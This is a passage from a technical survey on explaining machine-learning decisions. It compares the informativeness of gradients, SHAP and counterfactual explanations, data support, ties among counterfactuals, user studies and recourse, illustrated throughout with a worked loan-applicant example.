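With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five inputs are enough for a probability above 90%. When ten features vary together, 2ε/(Lδ) becomes 0.4¹⁰, and the formula gives about 22,000 inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues round to 20,000. The formula assumes the change peaks away from the edges of the range. A change that peaks in a corner of the ten-dimensional range would need about a thousand times as many inputs.

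A few queries to the model are enough for the loan applicant. With her debt fixed at 10, incomes of 46, 50, 55 and 60 get scores of −2, −2, −1 and 0. A counterfactual search is a series of such queries, so the remedy is a reason to use methods that look as far from the instance as the question requires. But someone must first know what to ask, and the applicant usually can't run the lender's model.

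### What an explanation rules out

Someone who queries a model sees its predictions only for the inputs she tries. What she can conclude about the inputs in between depends on what she already knows about the model. Günther and colleagues include this prior knowledge in their definition of an informative explanation.

The recipient of an explanation starts with the set of all models she considers possible. Learning the prediction for the instance lets her discard every model that gives a different one. The explanation then lets her discard every model that would have received a different explanation. An explanation that eliminates no further models is trivial. To be informative, it must leave a set that is less complex, not just smaller.

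Their measure of complexity is how well the set can fit random noise. Draw n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ from the population, toss a coin for each to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the model in the set whose outputs best match the labels. The average quality of the best match is the Rademacher complexity,

Rₙ(F) = E sup (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ),

where the supremum is over the models f in the set F. If the set can match any labels at all, knowing that the real model is in it doesn't help anyone predict the model's other outputs.

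If the model is known to be linear, the gradient and one output determine the whole model. But if the applicant wrongly assumed that the loan model was linear, she would infer from her score of −2 and her gradient that no income could get her the loan.

The result changes if the possible models also include linear functions with tiny, steep wiggles. The gradient at a point then depends on the wiggle there, not on the overall trend. Knowing the gradient still rules out many models, but the remaining ones are as flexible as the original set, so the gradient isn't informative.

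The same applies if the model may be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. For any random inputs and labels, Günther and colleagues take the function that best matches the labels and change it around the instance until it has the required gradient. The changed region is too small to contain any of the random inputs, so the function matches the labels as well as before. Gradients become informative if the slope and how quickly it can change are both limited, but limiting only the slope is not enough.

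SHAP uses outputs from a much larger region, and by completeness its attributions reveal the model's average output. The applicant's attributions of −2 and +1 add up to −1, and her score is −2, so the customers' average score must be −1. Knowing this average hardly restricts a sufficiently flexible model. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, because such a tree can fit any random sample with very small branches and still have the required average. SHAP remains uninformative even if the model is a sum of separate trees, one for each feature, although it then gives each feature's contribution exactly.

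A defender of local explanations can object that this standard tests what an explanation reveals about inputs drawn from the whole population, whereas the gradient is meant to describe the model right next to the instance. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient results may seem somewhat obvious in hindsight. To the further objection that an explanation should only give a reason for one decision, they reply that all practical methods examine the model at other inputs, so the explanation necessarily restricts what the model can do there.

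The standard is also lenient because it counts any reduction in complexity, however small. An informative explanation may therefore still be of little use. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information for future work.

### Strong and weak counterfactuals

How much a counterfactual reveals about the model depends on what the search guarantees. A weak counterfactual is any input that gets a different answer from the instance. A strong counterfactual is the nearest such input, so it also shows that every closer input gets the same answer as the instance.

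Günther and colleagues find a similar contrast for anchors, which are rules that cover the instance and other inputs that usually get the same answer. "The lender rejects everybody with an income of 50 or less" is an anchor without exceptions. The table summarises their main results.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited slope and curvature |
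| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | a tree of limited depth, or a function with limited slope if the counterfactual's score is disclosed |
| Strong counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any differentiable function |

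This is the strongest result in favor of the view that an explanation should cross the decision boundary, but only if the search finds the nearest counterfactual. According to Günther and colleagues, practical software returns weak counterfactuals because it uses shortcuts that find a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

A weak counterfactual can mislead people who mistake it for a strong one. Suppose a search returns an income of 55 thousand and no debt, a total change of 20 thousand. If the applicant believes this is the nearest approval, she will conclude that no smaller change would be enough, but raising her income by 15 thousand would get her the loan.

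Fokkema et al. (2023) prove another impossibility theorem, which also covers counterfactuals. No single attribution method can always point towards a better decision and also be robust, meaning that its output doesn't jump when the instance changes slightly. Suppose a model approves everyone whose value is below −1 or above 1. Someone at −0.1 should go down, and someone at 0.1 should go up. An attribution that changes gradually between them must pass through zero, where it gives no direction. A counterfactual jumps from −1 to 1 instead. One way around this is to return several answers, in this case by giving people near zero both directions.

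### What a limit on the slope adds

In the loan example, much of the information can come from prior knowledge. Suppose the lender guarantees that no change of a thousand in income or debt moves the score by more than 0.2. The applicant's score is −2, so she needs at least 2/0.2 = 10 thousand of total change to reach 0. She therefore knows, before receiving an explanation, that no smaller change would get her approved.

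The gradient adds nothing to this unless she knows how far it holds. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers report a gradient with a radius and a limit on how much the gradient changes within it. In the loan model, the gradient stays the same for total changes of up to 5 thousand. Within that distance she can gain at most 0.5 points, by paying off 5 thousand of debt, which would raise her score to −1.5. From there she would need a further change of at least 1.5/0.2 = 7.5 thousand, or 12.5 thousand in total.

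| What the applicant knows | Approval is impossible for a total change of less than |
|---|---|
| Her score | no limit known |
| Her score and the slope limit | 10 |
| The same, and that the gradient is constant within 5 | 12.5 |
| The nearest counterfactual, with a guarantee that it is the nearest | 15 |

A slope limit also makes a weak counterfactual informative if she knows its score. An applicant with an income of 100 and no debt scores 9, so everybody within 9/0.2 = 45 thousand of that applicant gets the loan. The nearest counterfactual, at an income of 60 and a debt of 10, scores 0, so the same calculation doesn't guarantee approval for anyone around it. A distant approval can therefore reveal more about which other applications would succeed.

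With a slope limit, even an attribution against a distant customer can be useful. Compared with the customer whose income is 80 and whose debt is 30, the applicant's income gets an attribution of −6. If she also knows that the score is a sum of separate terms for income and debt, she can infer that the term for an income of 80 is 6 points higher than hers. Lowering income from 80 to 60 can remove at most 20 × 0.2 = 4 of those points, so an income of 60 is worth at least 2 points more than hers, which is enough for approval.

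She still can't tell what a small raise would do, because an income term that fell by 0.5 between 45 and 47.5 and then rose by 0.2 per thousand would give the same −6. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that their result still applies to complete and linear methods when the model's slope is limited, and this is true for inputs close to the applicant. Farther away, a tight enough limit stops the result from applying, because it rules out the steep compensating slopes that their proof uses.

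### Whether trained models are better behaved

All these theorems cover models that people may never train, so their practical importance depends on how close real models come to the worst case. The evidence on this is mixed. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the gradient sometimes did much better than guessing, which suggests that some of those networks were fairly smooth. They suspect that models for tabular data can be quite simple. Their image results don't suggest similar smoothness. However, Günther and colleagues cite work showing that image classifiers can have low curvature and still be accurate, so a developer may be able to train a model for which gradients are informative.

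The definition of "simple" also has to suit the explanation. A linear function with tiny wiggles is simple on a large scale, but its gradients reveal almost nothing. The loan model doesn't satisfy the condition that Günther and colleagues use for gradients, because its slope for income jumps from 0 to 0.2 at an income of 50. This jump violates any limit on the curvature, even though the slope itself stays bounded.

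Reporting more explanations does not remove the need for prior knowledge. Günther and colleagues point out that a set of individually uninformative explanations is itself uninformative, however large it is. Querying the model directly also requires prior knowledge. If the model may be any differentiable function, its values between the queried points could be almost anything, however many points are queried. Bilodeau and colleagues' guarantee for querying holds only because it assumes a limit on the model's slope.

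Newer work extends the negative results and looks for ways to deal with them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The result concerns differences between models rather than between inputs. If income and debt were closely correlated among the lender's customers, income could matter more in one model and debt more in another, similarly good one. The paper describes its result as complementary to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

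*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations have two separate problems. Their meaning is often not what people intuitively expect, and popular methods are uninformative about complex models. The applicant's −2 for income illustrates the first problem, since it is a comparison that looks like advice. Explaining what the number means would solve that problem, but the second requires a guarantee about the model.

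Someone also has to check the lender's guaranteed slope limit. An auditor could disprove it by finding two applications whose scores differ too much for how similar the applications are, but could never prove it with a finite number of queries. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study a related problem, in which an auditor or a group of users pools the model's decisions and explanations and checks whether they are consistent. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes.

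## Whether the nearest counterfactual is a meaningful one

A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest reveals more about a flexible model than a gradient or a SHAP value does. But it also reflects the model's accidental behavior. Training shapes a model's predictions where there are examples, but the model also returns predictions where there are none. If the prediction happens to change in a region without examples, a counterfactual from that region is correct but may be no use to the person who asked for it. The dispute is about whether an explanation should stop just past the decision boundary or continue until it reaches inputs that resemble real cases.

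### Invisible changes to images

The problem is easiest to see with images. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers were already generating counterfactuals for deep networks in the form of adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that make a classifier return a different answer. One algorithm, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that moves a picture into another class, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". People can barely see the change, yet the network may put the new picture in an entirely different class.

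Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A picture is 2 points short of a different class, the same gap as between the loan applicant and approval. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 points, and hardly anyone would notice. Changing 200 pixels by the full 1 also adds 2 points, but it leaves visible specks. The straight-line distance is 2 for the first change and about 14.1 for the second, so the nearest counterfactual is the first. The Manhattan distance is 200 for both, so it doesn't rule out the first change either. The loan model has only two features, so a change of 2 points can't be spread thinly enough to go unnoticed.

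Wachter and colleagues suggest informally that adversarial images work because they are slightly outside the "space of real-images". They conclude that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is. They also blame the distance measures, since most methods for finding adversarial perturbations favour small changes to many variables. In their view, counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for images until researchers can better describe which images are realistic.

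In *BoXoR-C*, Maratea and Lugubre describe an adversarial example as a counterfactual in which people cannot perceive the change. This is not quite enough to separate the two. The lender rejects someone with a debt of 10 and an income of 59.99 but approves someone with the same debt and an income of 60, though the two applicants are almost indistinguishable. The model has made no mistake, because the cut-off has to be somewhere. With an adversarial image, the new answer is wrong. A picture of a cat with faint noise added still shows a cat, even if the network now classifies it as a dog.

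A counterfactual search can't detect such mistakes because it uses only the model's outputs, not the correct answers. A person can check an altered image by looking at it, but nobody knows whether an imaginary loan applicant would have repaid. A developer can still learn from the invisible change that the network is fragile.

### Approvals that no real case supports

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, look for the same problem in tabular data. They trained two classifiers on a two-feature version of the iris flower data, and both were 78% accurate on the test cases. One, a random forest, assigned a small square in the middle of one class's region to another class. The other assigned a class to a whole corner of the chart that was far from any training data. These regions need not harm the model's predictions, but Laugel and colleagues argue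 that an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be useless to a physician, if not very dangerous.

A counterfactual is called justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model classified correctly, and the model gives the same answer all along that path. Otherwise, it is called unjustified.

The loan model has no unjustified approvals. But suppose a flaw from training makes it also approve anyone with an income between 46 and 47 and a debt between 9.5 and 10.5, although no past customer in that range repaid a loan. The applicant's nearest counterfactual is now an income of 46 with her debt unchanged. This counterfactual is true, since the lender would approve her with one more thousand of income. But the lender would reject her again at 48, and every path from this small square to the other approvals passes through rejections.

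To find out how common such squares are, Laugel and colleagues designed a test called Local Risk Assessment:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in a different class from the instance. Its distance is the radius of a ball around the instance.
2. Draw many random inputs from the ball, run the model on them, and keep those that get the new class.
3. Link inputs that are less than a small distance ε apart. An input is justified if a chain of links connects it to the training case.
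4. Extend the search outwards in shells, as far as the next training case each time, because a chain may run outside the ball or end at a different training case. Any group that stops growing without reaching one is unjustified.

The value of ε is the largest distance between any sampled input and its nearest neighbour. The test reports whether it found any unjustified counterfactuals in the ball and, if so, their share of the counterfactuals. It can miss a small pocket of them if the sample is too small, and it is meant for data with few features.

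In one illustration, a forest of three trees separated two interlocking half-moons with 98% accuracy. The test still found a region near one instance that contained no training case of the class the forest assigned there. Laugel and colleagues report that the risk of unjustified counterfactuals was high for several datasets, and that most of the counterfactual methods they examined did not distinguish them from justified ones.

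The faulty square's share of the approvals can understate the danger. Suppose the nearest past customer whom the lender rightly approved had an income of 62.5 and a debt of 15. The ball around the applicant then has a radius of about 18.2, and the faulty square makes up less than 2% of the approvals inside it. A method that picks one of these approvals at random would rarely pick one from the square, but a method that finds the nearest approval would do so every time.

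Being justified is also a weak requirement. In the original loan model, a person with an income of 45 and a debt of −10 is approved with a score of exactly 0. If the model accepts negative debts, a path of approvals runs from this impossible person to an income of 50 with the same debt, then to an income of 55 with no debt, and on to real customers. The impossible person is therefore justified under the definition, which excludes isolated pockets but doesn't require a counterfactual to resemble a real person.

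### What data support costs

A stricter requirement is data support, which means the counterfactual must lie where real cases occur. FACE ("feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations"), a method that Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues published in 2020, imposes this requirement. The requirement usually moves the counterfactual further from the instance.

To see by how much, keep the original loan model and change the customers. Suppose people with higher incomes have larger mortgages, so that nobody with an income of a owes less than 0.4a − 10. At the applicant's income of 45 the minimum is 8, so her debt of 10 is low but not unheard of. At an income of 60 the minimum is 14. Her nearest approval by total change, an income of 60 and a debt of 10, therefore describes nobody the lender has dealt with. A supported approval has to meet two conditions:

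a ≥ 55 + d/2 and d ≥ 0.4a − 10.

The nearest point that meets both has an income of 62.5 and a debt of 15. The total change is 22.5 instead of 15, and the straight-line distance is 18.2 instead of 13.4.

This counterfactual is more realistic, but it is a worse account of what the lender requires. It adds 5 to the applicant's debt only because people with that income tend to owe more. Since debt lowers the score, her income must then rise by a further 2.5. The lender would approve her if she got a raise of 15 and stayed in the same home. Every change in the nearest approval is necessary, but this is no longer guaranteed under the support requirement.

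An applicant may not be able to change her income and nothing else. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating a change of income together with a change of career, so that the counterfactual is realistic. A new job might well come with a move and a mortgage. Whether the explanation should include the mortgage debt depends on whether she wants to know which changes are required for approval or what her life would look like if she were approved.

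Someone also has to choose how far a counterfactual may fall short of the minimum debt, and this choice is as open as the choice of a neighbourhood's width. If it may fall short by 2, the nearest counterfactual has an income of 61.25 and a debt of 12.5. If it may fall short by 4, the original answer, an income of 60 and a debt of 10, is acceptable again.

### Measuring distance and support separately

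*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) measures distance to the decision boundary and data support separately. The data are drawings of simple shapes, handwritten digits, chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters with plot summaries. In each case, a pretrained network called an encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, its embedding. A linear classifier, the head, then assigns a class to the embedding.

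The search for a counterfactual moves through embedding space in small steps towards the class with the second-highest score, staying within a fixed distance of its starting point. It succeeds if the predicted class changes before the steps run out. Gemou and colleagues estimate the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the two highest scores by how steeply that gap changes. They measure support by the distance from the embedding to the 20th-nearest example of the second class, so a smaller distance means more support.

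The first formula assumes that the slope at the instance continues to the boundary. The loan applicant's income is in the flat region, so the formula would give a distance of 2/0.1 = 20, although the boundary is 13.4 away. Linear heads have no flat regions, so the formula suits this experiment better than it would suit many other models.

For each kind of data, Gemou and colleagues compared the two encoders with the closest accuracy.

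| Data | Encoders | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) | Gap in search success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ResNet50, ViT | 1 | 65 |
| Shapes | ResNet50, ViT | 1 | 53 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50, ViT | 1 | 27 |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0 | 19 |
| Posters with plots | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 2 | 15 |

Some of these gaps may come from differences in scale between the encoders' embeddings. The search used the same maximum distance for both, but a distance of 1 can be a large step among one encoder's embeddings and a small one among another's.

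Gemou and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a second experiment by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the head, each time from a different random start. For film reviews with the BERT encoder, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places, while the success rate varied by 33 points. For one combination of encoders on posters and plots, the success rate varied by 59 points and accuracy by 2. The effect was sometimes small, as with ViT on chest X-rays, where the success rate varied by only 6 points. Still, two lenders with equally accurate models could give the same applicant very different counterfactuals, and checking accuracy would not reveal this to either lender.

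Some searches crossed the boundary but ended where there were few examples of the new class. Gemou and colleagues also found that distance to the boundary predicted a search's success much better than accuracy did, and that adding support improved the predictions further. This is good evidence that distance and support carry different information. They also argue that a search has to reach a supported region to be effective, because the rate of supported changes closely followed the overall success rate. That is weaker evidence, since the two rates would also move together if a constant share of all changes happened to be supported.

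A small case study added a term that pulls the search towards examples of the new class. For one handwritten 8, the ordinary search failed to reach a 3, while the modified search reached one and ended closer to real 3s. The modified search also used a different step size and maximum distance, so the added term may not fully explain the improvement. Gemou and colleagues caution that a changed embedding may not correspond to a plausible image.

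### Artificial inputs in SHAP and LIME

Switching from counterfactuals to attributions doesn't avoid the problem. Laugel and colleagues note that explanation methods that treat the model as a black box generally create artificial inputs and use the model to label them. LIME and SHAP both do this.

When SHAP compares the applicant with the customer who has an income of 80 and a debt of 30, one of the mixtures it uses has an income of 80 and a debt of 10. The loan model scores this mixture 4. Given the mortgages described above, nobody with an income of 80 owes less than 22, so the mixture resembles no real customer.

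Suppose another lender's model gives this one mixture a score of 0 and otherwise agrees with the first. The two models agree on every real customer. But the attribution for the applicant's income changes from −6 to −4, and the attribution for her debt changes from +2 to 0, because half of each attribution comes from a comparison that involves an imaginary person.

SHAP's original definition avoids such mixtures, but in the removal firm's hiring model it credited lifting ability for a decision that depended only on sex. Hugh Chen and colleagues put the choice in the title of a 2020 paper, "True to the Model or True to the Data?" An explanation that can use any input stays true to the model, but it may depend on behaviour that never affects anyone. Restricting it to realistic inputs keeps it true to the data, but it may then credit features the model ignores.

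The same choice arises with counterfactuals. If the question is what the flawed lender's model does, an income of 46 is the right answer. An auditor should want to know about it, and so should an applicant who only wants to get the loan before the flaw is fixed. If the question is what distinguishes people who get loans from people who don't, the flaw is irrelevant and the explanation should leave it out. Requiring data support therefore suits the second question, but it can hide the behaviour that matters for the first.

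### Several counterfactuals at the same distance

Even when every candidate counterfactual is realistic, several may tie for nearest. This happened with the applicant under one scaling of income and debt, where one of the nearest approved counterfactuals changed only her income and another changed both her income and her debt.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example in which counterfactuals for the same decision change different features. A program decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and her favourite activity. It chooses the beach on hot days. It chooses the mountains if the day is mild and she likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, it chooses the mountains. Changing the temperature to hot or freezing would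 change the decision, and so would changing her activity to reading or skiing. Each of these counterfactuals changes only one feature, so one person could correctly attribute the decision to the temperature and another to the friend's favourite activity.

Ties are common in trained models too, at least when distance is the number of features that change. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to list all the nearest counterfactuals for 3,755 predictions by tree-based models. For the 3,327 predictions where the computation finished within five minutes, the number of nearest counterfactuals ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. These counts include different new values for the same feature. Incomes of 60 and 600, for example, are equally close to the applicant under this distance, since both change one feature.

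Maratea and Lugubre call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. They warn that it reduces trust and allows cherry-picking. For instance, a lender could choose the counterfactual that makes it look best. They propose grouping similar cases and checking whether their counterfactuals change the same features. They treat a group's explanations as unreliable if the changed features vary a lot within the group.

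Wachter and colleagues see less of a problem, since they recommend offering several counterfactuals anyway. A single one may name only facts that the person cannot change, even if changing something else would also work. They warn that although a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. This warning matters more when counterfactuals tie, since the software may have picked the only one of nineteen that doesn't mention race.

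### Five kinds of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper define nine desirable properties, or axioms, for counterfactuals and prove which of them can hold together. Their analysis yields five kinds of counterfactual. The table shows each kind for the loan applicant, assuming that all amounts are whole thousands and no debt exceeds 90.

| Kind | What it consists of | For the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | values that every case in the class has | none |
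| Local necessary reason | values of the instance such that replacing them with any others changes the answer | none |
| Global sufficient reason | values that rule out the class wherever they occur | an income of 60 together with a debt of 10 |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | the same, using only values that the instance lacks | an income of 100 |
| Credulous sufficient reason | new values that change the answer if the rest of the instance stays as it is | an income of 60 |

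The applicant has no necessary reasons because some changes to her income and debt leave her rejected. An income of 100 is a sceptical reason because it is enough for approval even with a debt of 90. An income of 60 is only a credulous reason, because it is enough for approval with her debt of 10 but not with a debt of 20.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method that picks counterfactuals by distance returns credulous reasons, the weakest kind, so changing the distance measure cannot produce a stronger guarantee. They also prove that a method cannot always return an answer if it uses only new values and guarantees the change wherever those values occur. For example, a model with two yes-or-no features might approve only people with "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Someone with "no" for both needs to change the second value and keep the first, so a guarantee for her has to include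 the value she keeps.

### Guaranteeing the change without a distance

Ignatiev and colleagues build their formal counterfactual explanations around that point. Each explanation lists the features to change, with their new values, and the features to keep. The model must then return the new answer whatever values the other features take. Suppose a model has three features, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if the first two are both 1 or if the third is 1. For the instance (1, 0, 0), which gets 0, one explanation is to change the second feature to 1 and keep the first, whatever the third is. Another is to change the third feature to 1, whatever the others are.

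The method doesn't use a distance, but it needs a solver, a program that can prove statements about all of a model's inputs. It starts by allowing every feature to change, then goes through them one at a time, fixing a feature at its original value if a different answer is still possible. This leaves a set of changes, none of which can be removed, and an input that gets the new answer. The method then goes through the unchanged features and frees each one that the new answer doesn't depend on.

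The only feature the applicant needs to change is her income, because clearing her debt would not be enough. But the method doesn't look for the smallest raise. The solver might find an income of 60, which works only if her debt stays at 10, or an income of 100, which works whatever her debt. A larger change can bring a broader guarantee, so someone still has to choose between them. Ignatiev and colleagues offer an optional step that looks for an input further from the boundary, and they note that a similar step could minimise the change instead.

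The tests covered 21 datasets, using tree-based models and small neural networks with at most 1,121 parameters. The method finished for all 3,755 predictions with both types of model, and the median explanation changed one feature. It changed no more features than DiCE, a popular counterfactual tool, in 87% of the comparisons for trees and 80% for networks. On average, 58% of the features were free for trees and 17% for networks, and 22% of the network explanations covered nothing beyond a single input. For networks, the optional step raised the average share of free features to 22% and lowered the share of single-input explanations to 12%. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the results do not show that the method would work for large ones.

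The guarantee applies to the model, not the data. For the lender with the faulty square of approvals, a solver could prove that "change your income to 46 and keep your debt at 10" is a correct formal counterfactual.

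## What people and the law need from an explanation

If the applicant only wants the loan, she needs to know only that an income of 46, in the faulty square, would get her approved. That approval is also good evidence for a complaint, but it misleads her if she wants to know what the lender normally requires. How far from the instance to search for an explanation may therefore depend on what the person wants to do with it.

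Wachter and colleagues say an explanation can help a person understand a decision about her, give her grounds to contest it, or show her what to change to get a better one. They argue that counterfactuals serve all three aims, and they want companies to provide them after favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones.

### Which explanation serves which aim

Researchers use the word "recourse" for a change that a person could make to get a better decision. Providing recourse is the clearest reason for an explanation to cross the decision boundary, because the nearest counterfactual gives the applicant a target, an income of 60. Neither the gradient nor a comparison with all the lender's customers provides one.

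Someone who contests a decision wants to find a mistake in her record or an unlawful ground for the decision, not to change anything about herself. Wachter and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals can guide her as she checks the record. If the lender recorded an income of 45 but she earns 62, the counterfactual shows that she was refused the loan because of the mistake.

But a single counterfactual can also discourage her from making a complaint that would succeed. Suppose she really earns 56 and has no debt, so both entries in her record are wrong. Her correct score is 0.2, and the lender should have approved her. The counterfactual doesn't mention debt, and 56 is less than 60, so she may conclude that correcting the record would be pointless. She would be better off with a list of all the features the model used and the values it had for her, which a full feature attribution includes.

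Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation designed to find the easiest change may conceal that a decision depended largely on something the person can't change, such as her race. She may need to know this to complain that the decision was unlawful, even though it doesn't help her work out what to change.

Understanding is the vaguest of the three aims. The applicant may want to know why she was rejected rather than approved, what was unusual about her application, or how the lender treats very similar applicants. Each of the three positions answers one of these questions. Experimenters need a measurable outcome, so they often test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers in new cases.

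### What people like and what they learn

People can prefer one explanation to another without learning more from it. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Volunteers who had seen counterfactual explanations predicted better than those who had seen descriptions with no explanation, but no better than those who had seen causal explanations, which use "because" instead of "if". Volunteers still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying than the causal ones and trusted them more.

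In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) found that people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted an app's decisions no more accurately after seeing them. The 177 participants in this first experiment saw 16 decisions by an app that judged either whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving or whether a chemical was safe. They rated how helpful each explanation was, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. In a second experiment, participants made their own decisions about the new cases instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did.

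These experiments bear only partly on how far an explanation should look, because both kinds of explanation had the same content. In one version, the explanation was that a man was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach, and in the other, that he would have been over it on an empty stomach. With only two possible values, anyone can work out one version from the other. But an applicant who is told "The lender rejected you because your income was 45" can't work out that she needs 60. Warren and colleagues found that people understood explanations about categories more readily than explanations about quantities.

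More recently, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanation, one got scores for the importance of each feature, one got a single counterfactual, and one got an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature instead of one point. For the loan applicant, an interval counterfactual could be "an income of 60 to 70 and a debt of 0 to 10", since the lender approves every combination in those ranges. She could learn from it that earning more than 60 does no harm, which a single counterfactual would not show.

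In the first part of the experiment, participants saw the AI's price and the explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. The difference was close to significant for single counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and less so for importance scores (p = 0.163). Röber and colleagues describe intervals as superior to the other explanations, but the differences between explanation types were not statistically significant.

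It is also doubtful that the interval group understood the model better. In the second part, participants saw only the features of new houses and guessed what the AI would predict, and no group did significantly better than any other. In the third part, they chose whether to give their own estimate or let the AI decide. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, though not when three of the ten features were hidden. Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on their own estimates. The interval group's better estimates in the first part may therefore have come from trusting the AI's price more rather than from knowing how the AI calculated it.

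Greater trust in a model is harmful when the model is wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier study of an app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactual explanations did not help participants predict the right answers in test cases, and participants followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

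### Close counterfactuals and typical ones

Two other experiments bear on whether a counterfactual should be the nearest case with a different answer or a more typical one. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) used a game in which players fed a pack of aliens and had to discover which mixture of five plants made it grow. A decision tree calculated the growth. After every second round, the game showed players which choices would have worked better. One group saw the closest better choice, and the other saw only choices that occurred in the tree's training data.

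Kuhl and colleagues expected the training-data group to learn more. They recruited 100 people, of whom 74 passed the quality checks. But the group that saw the closest choices ended up with larger packs. The difference was significant only in the last two of the twelve rounds, and not over the game as a whole. Both groups rated the feedback as about equally helpful. The group with the larger packs was no better at naming the plants that mattered, and did not do so significantly more often than chance.

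The result favours the nearest counterfactual, but the gaps in the training data were artificial. Kuhl and colleagues generated every combination of plants and kept a sample, so the missing combinations were no less plausible than the ones they kept. In the version of the loan example with mortgages, by contrast, an income of 60 with a debt of 10 is missing because people with that income owe more. The game provides little evidence about whether data support matters in cases like that.

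Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing tool and 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. The students knew the right answer and the network's answer, and had to edit each picture to help the network label it correctly. Their edits were larger than those of three of the four algorithms tested, including Wachter and colleagues' method. This was true even of the half who were told to make the smallest possible changes. The edited digits also looked more like typical examples of the right digit. In a pilot where five people edited quick drawings, participants added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had mistaken for a mushroom, while the algorithms made almost invisible changes to a few pixels.

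Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical examples, but they measured what people draw, not what they would rather receive. The procedure they describe gave the students no sign of when the network's answer had changed, so a student who wanted to be sure of changing it would have gone well past the boundary. They also averaged the students' pictures before comparing them with the algorithms', and an average of many drawings of a 5 may look more typical than any one of them. Averaging can't explain why the edits were large, because it can only reduce the measured distance from the original.

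The two results are compatible, because a player who wants a better next move has a different aim from a student who wants to make a digit recognisable. The game was also unusually favourable to counterfactuals. Players could freely choose any number of leaves from each plant, so they could immediately make every suggested change.

### From a changed record to an action

The loan applicant can't set her income to 60 in the same way. She can look for a better-paid job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and each of these may change other entries in her record. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that uses income and length of employment. Someone who raises her income by changing jobs resets her length of employment to zero and may be rejected again. If she waits for a raise, her length of employment grows in the meantime, so a smaller raise than the explanation suggests may be enough.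 If the explanation mentions only income, she may not know that changing jobs is risky.

Time can also make a suggested change pointless. In another of their examples, a person could get credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If getting the raise would take six months of especially hard work, he might as well wait.

One reply is to search over actions instead of inputs. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues propose this in their work on recourse through interventions. An intervention sets one or more features to new values and lets the consequences follow. The search is for the action A that solves

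min over A: cost(A), subject to f(x_A) ≥ 0.

Here x_A is the record the person would have after the action took effect on all her features, and f(x_A) ≥ 0 means the lender would approve her. Calculating x_A requires a causal model of how a change in one feature affects the others.

Suppose the applicant would borrow another 0.4 thousand for every extra thousand she earned, perhaps for a larger home. If she follows the nearest counterfactual and raises her income by 15, her debt rises to 16. Her score is then 2 − 1.6 − 1 = −0.6, and the lender rejects her. She needs a raise of 18.75, which would bring her income to 63.75 and her debt to 17.5. If she would instead pay off 0.2 thousand of debt for every extra thousand she earned, a raise of about 13.6 would be enough. The nearest counterfactual can therefore understate or overstate the raise she needs.

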